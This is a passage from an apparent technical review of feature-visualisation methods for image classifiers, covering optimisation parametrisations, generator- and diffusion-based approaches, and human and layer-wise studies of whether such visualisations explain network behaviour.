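In a study with 58 participants, VITAL also received top ratings about ten times as often as the other methods, and people's descriptions of its images came closer to the class name. In a second study, 42 participants did the task with partly covered photographs. For hidden units, they were right in 95 per cent of trials with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with Fourier images. Görgün and colleagues report no control group without visualisations. In a pilot study by Fel and colleagues, people without visualisations were right 83 per cent of the time when the second covering square was placed where it left the activation highest. If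 Görgün and colleagues placed their squares in the same way, participants could have given most of the correct answers without a visualisation.

VITAL's images are clear, but they can include features that do not affect the class score. The standard version's loss for a class does not contain that score, so the image shows whatever the network detects in photographs of the class. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the activations by their contribution to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and the colour under it remained. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The images also depend heavily on the reference photographs. When they added 20 photographs from outside the class, CLIP's accuracy on ResNet50's images fell from 67 to 47 per cent, although ResNet50 itself still classified nearly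 all of them correctly.

VITAL avoids the objection that Zhou and colleagues later raised against activation maximisation, that the image that activates a feature most strongly may be unlike those that usually activate it. VITAL takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. For a hidden unit, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

### MACO as a step towards explanations in words

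Other methods still use MACO as a component. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses it to explain in words why a classifier gave a photograph its label. The method finds the six neurons that contributed most to the decision and runs MACO for 512 steps on the sum of their activations. It then looks for the short descriptions that best match the resulting image in CLIP's feature space. Because MACO tends to repeat patterns, the method compares the descriptions with six random crops instead of the whole image. For one photograph of a cat, the result was "whisker spots".

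As a check, Yamauchi and colleagues made such images for 1,000 photographs and had the classifier label them. ResNet-50 gave 92 per cent of the images the same label as the original photograph, far above the 29 per cent for MACO in Görgün and colleagues' comparison, though the targets there were class scores. A vision transformer gave the original label to only 11 per cent of its images. When Yamauchi and colleagues used features of a TopK sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, the vision transformer's figure rose to 99 per cent and ResNet-50's fell to 83 per cent.

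Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the transformer's failure to neurons that mix several concepts. Negative neuron values may also contribute. A neuron with a value of −2 and a weight of −1 in the class score contributes +2, so it can be among the top six. Raising its value to 3 would change that contribution to −3 and lower the class score. This cannot happen with ResNet-50, whose final features come from ReLUs and are never negative, and it should rarely happen with TopK, which keeps the largest values, most of them positive. Minimising the negative neurons instead of maximising them would test this explanation.

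The autoencoder keeps only 10 per cent of its features active on any input, yet its success rate was high. If each of the six target features had an independent 10 per cent chance of being active at the start, at least one would supply an initial gradient in only 47 per cent of runs. The paper's objective uses the values after TopK. If the code does too, the changing crops and noise probably activated a target feature in many of the remaining runs.

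## Images generated by a network

A generator network restricts the image much more than MACO does, because it produces the whole image from a short code. The optimiser adjusts the code, while the weights of the generator and the target network stay fixed.

### A generator that inverts CaffeNet

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to invert CaffeNet. During that training, a photograph passes through CaffeNet as far as the first fully connected layer, fc6, which outputs 4,096 numbers. The generator must then reconstruct the photograph from these numbers alone. The training procedure penalises it if

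- the pixels differ from those of the photograph,
- CaffeNet's activations differ from those for the photograph, or
- another network can tell the reconstruction from a real photograph.

To visualise a unit, Nguyen and colleagues look for the code y that maximises

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where G is the generator, f is the target and λ is 0.005. Each run starts from a random code, whose distribution they do not specify, so the starting image is whatever the generator produces for that code. They clip every entry of the code to between 0 and 3σ, where σ is the entry's standard deviation on validation photographs. For example, an entry with a standard deviation of 2 can range from 0 to 6. The lower limit is zero because fc6 ends in ReLUs, so the codes of real photographs contain no negative numbers. Clipping keeps the code close to those used in the generator's training, and it improved the images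 substantially.

If the target is inactive at the start, the gradient with respect to the code is zero too, but a different random code may activate the target.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared generators for four of CaffeNet's layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from fully connected layers gave coherent objects, and fc6 worked best. They suggest the fragments repeat because each number in a convolutional code affects only a small part of the image, so the optimiser must adjust every part separately and no number determines whether the picture shows one robin or four.

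They chose λ, the learning rate and the number of steps by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so a clear image does not indicate that the optimiser has reached a high activation.

### Results on other networks

The same generator can visualise a network other than CaffeNet, because the optimiser only needs a gradient with respect to the image. Nguyen and colleagues tried four such networks:

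| Target network | Training data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 205 types of place | As good as for CaffeNet |
| Modified CaffeNet | Videos of 101 human actions | Recognisable but less sharp |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | Worse than for CaffeNet |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Worse than for GoogLeNet |

The generator had learned from ImageNet photographs, which mostly show objects, yet it produced convincing scenes for AlexNet. Changing the architecture worsened the images more than changing the training data. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generator works better for networks similar to the one it inverts, but they also consider it possible that gradients degrade through deeper networks. All these comparisons were judged by eye.

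For hidden units in CaffeNet, the generator's images often matched those that started from averages of photographs, but had more realistic colours and textures. However, the generator rendered the faces of people and animals poorly.

### Details from the target and details from the generator

According to *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, learned models of images give the most photorealistic visualisations. The paper also raises the central objection to this approach, which is that it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the learned model.

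Let x₁ be the amount of lawn mower in an image and x₂ the amount of grass. If the two always appear together in the training photographs, the generator might produce only images with x₁ = x₂ = c, where c is the code. A unit that responds only to mowers then has the response f = x₁ = c, and one that responds only to grass has f = x₂ = c. For either unit, the optimiser raises c, and the final image shows a mower on grass.

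Nguyen and colleagues use the same subject to argue for optimised images. They say that if the image for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit has learned to use the grass. That argument is sound if the optimiser is free to leave the grass out, but the generator may add it whatever the unit responds to.

One experiment tested how strongly the generator influences the result. Three more networks with CaffeNet's architecture each learned 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. The altered classes contained photographs cut into quarters and rearranged for the first network, photographs with swapped colour channels for the second, and blurred photographs for the third. The original generator was then used to visualise both groups of classes. The images for ordinary classes looked normal, while those for altered classes showed cut-up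 objects, false colours or washed-out detail.

The generated images for some classes lacked a complete object. Those for "tabby cat", for example, did not show a standard view of the whole animal, which appeared in only 3 per cent of the training photographs. In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues moved the photographs with standard views from five classes into five new classes and trained another network. The images generated for the new classes showed whole objects, such as a school bus with wheels and windows.

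These tests are good evidence that the generator does not impose a normal photograph on every target. They provide less evidence about details that do not affect the target. A unit trained on blurred photographs may respond less to sharp edges, so maximising its activation discourages them. If grass does not affect a unit's activation, nothing in the objective counteracts the generator's tendency to add it.

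### Repeated starts and a model of the code

Different random codes often lead to nearly the same image. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016), the images for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, are almost all close-ups of one plant against a green background. They resemble the nine photographs that activate the class most, but cardoon photographs in general are much more varied.

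Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding a model of typical codes and some noise to the update:

y ← y + ε₁(R(y) − y) + ε₂∇log P_c + noise.

Here P_c is the probability of the class, and R is a denoising autoencoder for codes. The difference R(y) − y points from the current code towards a more typical one. The corresponding term in the earlier method was −λy, which pulls every code towards zero whether or not codes near zero are typical.

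An autoencoder that worked on codes alone hardly changed the images. The results improved when the generator turned the code into an image and a classifier's first layers turned the image back into a code. The images for a class then varied in composition, much as real photographs do.

This variety shows more of what the class can look like, but, as with averaged starting images, some of it may not affect the class score.

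### Coordinate networks

A generator does not have to learn from photographs. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes compositional pattern-producing networks, which take the position of a pixel and output its colour:

(x, y) → (r, g, b).

Running the network at every position produces the whole image. The optimiser adjusts the network's weights, and each visualisation needs its own network.

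In a simple example, a row of three pixels at positions −1, 0 and 1 has brightness v = wx + b, where x is the pixel's position. The target depends only on the right-hand pixel, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (0, 0, 1). The gradient is then 1 for both w and b, so a step of size 0.1 changes the pixels by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The middle pixel brightens although it has no effect on the target. No choice of w and b can give a bright pixel between two dark ones.

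Larger networks can produce more complicated patterns. A typical network has eight hidden layers of 24 units each and 8,451 weights in total, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. Each weight affects the entire image, so broad patterns appear first and fine detail later.

In this design, a sigmoid follows the output layer, whose weights start at zero, so every pixel starts at 0.5 and the image is uniform grey whatever the random hidden weights are. The hidden weights have zero gradient at the first step because they affect the image only through the output layer's zero weights. Only the output layer changes at that step, and it begins to combine the patterns that the hidden layers compute. Two runs with different hidden weights can therefore start from the same image and end with different ones.

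The results look like paintings made with coloured light, and their style depends heavily on the coordinate network's number of layers and activation function. Smooth, glowing curves are therefore not evidence of what the target unit responds to. Evaluating the optimised coordinate network on a finer grid gives a larger image, but the target network never processed the additional pixels during optimisation.

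### Four reasons why the parametrisation matters

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives four reasons why a change of variables can change the result even though the objective stays the same:

1. **Easier optimisation.** The new variables can speed up progress in directions that were slow before, as linear preconditioning does with Fourier coefficients.
2. **Different basins of attraction.** The same starting image can lead to a different peak.
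3. **Additional constraints.** Some images become impossible, as with a coordinate network or a generator.
4. **Optimisation of another kind of object.** The variables can describe something other than a flat colour image, as long as a differentiable function turns it into one.

Partly transparent images are an example of the fourth reason. Each pixel has a colour and an opacity a between 0 and 1, and the target network receives

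a × colour + (1 − a) × background.

With a fixed background, the optimiser could use it as part of the picture. The method therefore draws a new random background at every step, so a region can become transparent only if its content hardly affects the response. It also multiplies the response by 1 minus the average opacity. A response of 10 at an average opacity of 0.9 scores 1, while a response of 8 at an average opacity of 0.4 scores 4.8. For a single unit, the opaque regions should be those the unit depends on.

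The same approach works for the surface of a three-dimensional object. The texture starts as random Fourier coefficients, and at every step the software renders the object from a random angle. In both cases the variables define a family of images, and the optimiser improves the average response over the family.

### Sharing variables between images

Reason 2 also explains how to align several visualisations. In a sequence of images whose target changes gradually from one unit to another, separate random starts would give the images different layouts, which would hide the effect of the changing target.

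*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* computes image i as

σ(U_i + S),

where σ is the sigmoid, U_i belongs to that image alone and S is common to all of them. S usually has a lower resolution, so it mainly affects the layout.

The article illustrates the effect with two numbers, x and y, that both minimise

L(z) = (z² − 1)².

The loss is zero at z = 1 and z = −1. The two numbers are aligned if they end at the same value. Gradient descent changes z at the rate −L′(z) = 4z(1 − z²), which moves positive numbers to 1 and negative numbers to −1.

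Suppose x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, and each is optimised separately. Initially, x changes at the rate 4 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.5, and it rises to 1. The initial rate for y is 4 × (−0.1) × 0.99 = −0.396, so y falls to −1 and the two are not aligned.

Now write x = s + u and y = s + v, where s is shared. The variable s affects both losses, so its rate is the sum 1.5 − 0.396 = 1.104. The rates of u and v are 1.5 and −0.396. Together they give

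- x a rate of 1.104 + 1.5 = 2.604, and
- y a rate of 1.104 − 0.396 = 0.708.

The value of y rises instead of falling. With a step size of 0.02, it becomes positive at the sixth step, when x is about 0.82. From then on, y's own gradient also points upwards, and both numbers reach 1.

The shared variable enlarges the basins of attraction of the aligned solutions but doesn't remove the other solutions. From x = 0.5 and y = −0.9, for example, y rises slightly at first, but x gets close to 1 and its gradient fades before y has moved far, so the pair ends at 1 and −1.

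With ten images, S receives the sum of all ten gradients, so a landmark that starts to form in several images tends to appear in the same place in the others. An eye at the same position in two images is therefore not evidence that both targets respond most strongly to an eye there. The optimisation for the published animation also penalises differences between neighbouring images, so shared variables are not the only source of its smoothness. *Feature Visualization* had already combined shared and separate variables in 2017, with an added term that keeps the activations of early layers similar.

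### Text prompts for diffusion models

Recent methods often replace the 2016 generator with a diffusion model that produces images from text. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) optimises one or more vectors in the prompt. A text encoder normally receives one such vector for each word, but the optimised vectors need not correspond to any word. A user can put fixed words such as "a texture of" before them to restrict what the images show.

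Pennisi and colleagues draw new starting noise for the diffusion model at every step, because with fixed noise the prompt could become specialised to that noise and fail with any other. A run starts from the initial values of the prompt vectors and has no single starting image.

Pennisi and colleagues object that the 2016 generator can only produce images like those it learned from, which may hide a classifier's biases. For CaffeNet's "bee" class, the 2016 generator produces bees, while DiffExplainer produces flowers without a bee. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies on flowers.

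The criticism is partly right, but the older generator produced scenes for a network trained on places, so its range is wider than they suggest. The bee may also be missing because the optimiser failed. They acknowledge that convergence depends on the random seed and that some runs get stuck in local optima and give unclear images. Comparing the class score for photographs of flowers with and without bees could support the claim of bias.

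*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) requires the prompt to consist of real words. It adjusts only a vector of 768 numbers, which precedes a sentence with up to six blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills in the blanks. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, then generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores it. A differentiable approximation to choosing a word lets the gradient pass from the classifier back to the vector.

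At first this gradient was often too small for the optimisation to converge. It shrinks on its long way through the diffusion model and BERT, so the cause is not an inactive target. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record, for each blank, the word with the best average result so far, and add the loss −log p, where p is BERT's probability for that word. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, this loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69. The gradient of this loss passes only through BERT to reach the vector.

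Success was measured as the share of 100 images generated from each final prompt that the classifier assigned to the target class. Averaged over 30 ImageNet classes, the extra loss raised this share from 12 to 75 per cent for six-word prompts and from 24 to 44 per cent for single words. The extra loss uses only the scores of words already tried, not the classifier's gradient, so much of the improvement may come from trial and error rather than gradient ascent.

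A prompt with just the class name reached 65 per cent. The optimised prompts did little better than the name alone (88 against 86 per cent) for 15 classes that the classifier recognises mainly by the object itself, but much better (63 against 43 per cent) for 15 classes that it recognises mainly by the surroundings.

Carnemolla and colleagues also tested how the start affects the result by replacing the first recorded word, normally random, with a misleading one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average result was 77 per cent with the misleading word and 75 per cent with the random one. In a normal run for "patio", the recorded words went from "head" and "book" through "house" and "courtyard" to "patio". The method seems robust to a bad first word, but the test is not very demanding, because any word with a better average result replaces the recorded one.

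A second check added the most important visual cue from DEXTER's written report on the class to the plain prompt with the class name. The average rose from 65 to 81 per cent, and the figure for "puck" rose from 0 to 79. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the cues reflect what the classifier uses. The cue may also help Stable Diffusion depict the right object, since "puck" has several meanings. Adding the cue to real photographs would separate the two effects.

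Zhou and colleagues call the text prompt an information bottleneck. Six words from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 carry at most about 89 bits of information, so Stable Diffusion and its noise determine almost everything else in the picture. In a user study by Carnemolla and colleagues, 100 participants compared generated images with the highlighted parts of photographs. They judged DEXTER's images closer in meaning and context and DiffExplainer's closer in shape, texture and colour, which is consistent with this concern. EnergyDPS avoids the bottleneck because it does not use a prompt.

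## Whether images grown from noise are processed like photographs

Researchers usually visualise a classifier to learn how it responds to photographs. An image grown from noise instead shows what raises the target most among the images the optimiser can reach. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for dogs and 10 for a fine purple grid that never occurs in photographs. Activation maximisation could produce the grid, even though the unit acts as a dog detector on every photograph.

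### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested InceptionV1 for this kind of mismatch. They reasoned that a good image for the class "cat" should contain features of cats, and should therefore activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Their targets were class scores, because it is clear what a class score should respond to. They made the images with Lucent's default Fourier parametrisation, starting from random noise. The test worked as follows:

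1. Choose ten ImageNet classes at random and make ten visualisations for each.
2. Run the visualisations and correctly classified photographs through the network, and record the activations in its 138 layers and sub-layers.
3. In each layer, correlate the activations for a class's visualisations with those for photographs of the same class.
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from one class and for pairs from different classes.
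5. Rescale the results so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations, not their sizes. If four units have activations of 9, 4, 2 and 1 on a photograph and 50, 3, 20 and 1 on a visualisation, the second and third units swap ranks and the correlation is 0.8. The correlations are then rescaled. Suppose that the correlation in some layer is 0.30 within a class, 0.20 between classes and 0.22 for the visualisations. The visualisations score 0.2, because 0.22 is one fifth of the way from 0.20 to 0.30.

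In the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Some rise near the output is expected, since the optimiser maximises a value computed directly from the last layers.

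Geirhos and colleagues would accept differences in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures. But the differences extend to layers thought to respond to parts of objects, so they conclude that the visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might be processed differently from photographs only because they differ from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these sets were still processed much more similarly than visualisations and photographs were. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, though visualisations may differ from the training data far more than either set does.

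The size of the mismatch is less certain than its existence. The correlation compares activations position by position, so the same pattern in another place counts as different. Photographs of one class also vary in layout, and the rescaling allows for that, but many visualisations repeat fragments across the whole image, which photographs rarely do. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show how much position affects the result. The rescaling can also magnify small errors. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, but in a layer where the baselines differ by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the visualisations' correlation still changes the score by 0.5.

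A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is wrong. Photographs of cats often contain sofas and carpets, which activate units of their own. An image that showed only what raises the "cat" score would lack these objects, so its activations would be less similar to those for the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a wrong explanation can also pass the test. If a unit responds only to grass and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, the activations will match those for photographs of cows. The researchers therefore regard the test as necessary but not sufficient. They applied it to one network and only to class scores, so the result may differ for hidden units.

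### What the highest and lowest responses reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrate that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead. This led them to ask when a visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable. Their theory assumes that the optimiser always succeeds. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the target f assigns each image a response between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with those responses, f_max and f_min. The user can then apply any rule to predict f(x) for every other image x. The rule's error is its largest mistake on any image.

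A user who ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, never makes an error larger than (f_max − f_min)/2. The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every function f, another function of the same kind has the same two images and responses, but the rule's error on it is at least (f_max − f_min)/2.

Two units that each depend on two pixels illustrate the problem:

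f₁ = 0.1 − 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

f₂ = 0.9 − 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

Both units have a maximum response of 1, at (0, 1), and a minimum of 0, at (1, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But on the image (1, 1), the first unit responds with 0.9 and the second with 0.1. Even a user who knows that both units are affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) cannot tell which unit produced the images.

| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), at least approximately? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min? |
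|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its slope has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is affine in several variables | No | No |
| It is affine in one variable, or constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half, and some affine functions of several variables can be recovered exactly.

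The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, so a better starting image or parametrisation cannot get around it. Using more images does not help either, because two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to them. Geirhos and colleagues note that the argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs.

The theorem does not rule out good predictions for a particular unit. It proves that a misleading counterpart exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but leave open how often this happens. The largest mistake may also occur on an image that nobody would photograph. Two units could agree on all photographs and differ only on speckle, and confusing them would not matter to a user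 interested only in photographs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well people predict responses to photographs.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs and asked which one strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1. The other photograph activates the channel very weakly. As a guide, participants saw nine images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. These images were either all optimised or all photographs.

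The first experiment tested ten people who knew about such networks on 45 channels. They were right in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50 per cent with neither. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, 23 people were right in 72 per cent of trials with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants had only a single strongly activating image as a guide, accuracy fell to 64 per cent with optimised images and 73 per cent with photographs.

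Borowski and colleagues made the optimised images in Lucid with the settings of Olah and colleagues. They maximised or minimised a channel's average value before the ReLU and added a diversity term. They do not state the starting image or the parametrisation separately, but with these settings the image normally starts as weak noise and is parametrised by scaled Fourier coefficients.

Photographs have an advantage in this task because the two test images are also photographs. Suppose a unit responds to feathers, and the photographs that activate it most all show birds against the sky. A participant who wrongly thinks the unit detects sky will still pick the test photograph of a bird against the sky. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that this might seem unfair, but reply that an explanation should help people understand how a network responds to natural images. This is a good reason to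 test with photographs, but it does not show that participants identified what the unit responds to.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that activates a channel strongly and made two copies, each with a different part covered by a grey or coloured square 40 per cent as wide as the image. One square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. In this task, someone who mistakes sky for the cause when the channel responds to feathers would tend to choose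 wrongly, by picking the copy that shows the sky and hides the feathers.

Participants were recruited online in five groups of 50. One group saw optimised images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of five photographs and four optimised images, one saw photographs blurred except for the most important region, and one had no guide. The optimised images were made with the same procedure as in the earlier experiments. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier task online with 130 people per group, to check that the online setting did not distort the results.

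| Experiment | Participants | Optimised images | Photographs | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | About 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, repeat of the earlier task | 130 per group | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 50 per group | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

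Photographs lost their advantage in the new task, but optimised images did not gain one, although this task should have favoured them if they isolate causes better than photographs do. Mixing the two types of image did not help, as accuracy was 66 to 67 per cent with either type alone and with both together.

However, the choice of explanation can make little difference to scores on this task. Participants without a guide were right in 60 per cent of trials, and they would have been right in 63 per cent by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered. Two of the researchers who designed the test did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants. A large square can also cover both the cause and things that accompany it, such as a beak and feathers. The result is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for optimised images, but a smaller square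 might reveal a small advantage.

### Other networks and less extreme photographs

The early experiments used only InceptionV1, for which Olah and colleagues had tuned their settings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first task to nine networks, with 84 units from each and at least 63 participants per network and type of image. With photographs, participants were right in about 80 per cent of trials for every network. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs in every network tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues left out optimised images for vision transformers because they found no method of producing them that they considered sound.

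Each run began with random noise and lasted at least 2,500 steps. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues searched for the largest weight on the diversity term at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. Weak activation therefore cannot explain why these images helped less than photographs. Optimised images were significantly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were far better for both.

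For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder test with less extreme photographs. The strongly activating ones came from near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and the weakly activating ones were correspondingly less extreme. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and fell almost to chance when they had optimised images. Even in this harder test, the stronger photograph was still among the top few per cent for the unit. The good results in the easier test are therefore weak evidence that people understand a unit's ordinary responses.

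Geirhos and colleagues used human scores from this type of task to test their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started new runs from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. A second measure, the distance of the whole path from a straight line, had no relation to the scores, so Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

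### Using optimised images alongside photographs

The best argument for optimised images is that they can suggest explanations that photographs leave open. Photographs of birds cannot easily separate feathers from beaks or sky, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, but an image containing only feathers would suggest that the feathers matter. A researcher could then check this on photographs, for example by covering the feathers. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other evidence such as photographs. The mixed group's result does not contradict this advice, because its participants could not run their own checks.

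### Varying only the start or the parametrisation

Each of the human tests above made its images with one procedure, so they cannot show whether another starting image or parametrisation would have helped. *Feature Accentuation* tested images that started from photographs, but it also changed the objective and had no comparison group with images grown from noise.

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared pixels with Fourier coefficients and found that the choice made little difference to how close the images came to photographs in a network's intermediate layers. Görgün and colleagues did matched runs of MACO and the Fourier method in 2025, and the two methods' images helped people understand hidden units about equally well. Bladon and Bent varied only the random seed in 2026, but they did not test whether the network processes the images like photographs.

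One could repeat the layer-by-layer test with several starts and parametrisations while keeping the target and the transformations fixed. Starts from photographs would need a control, because a photograph of a cat passes the test for "cat" before the first optimisation step. Starting from a photograph of a different class would avoid this problem. If a run started from a photograph of a dog and ended with activations like those for photographs of cats, even in the middle layers, the similarity would have to come from the optimisation.
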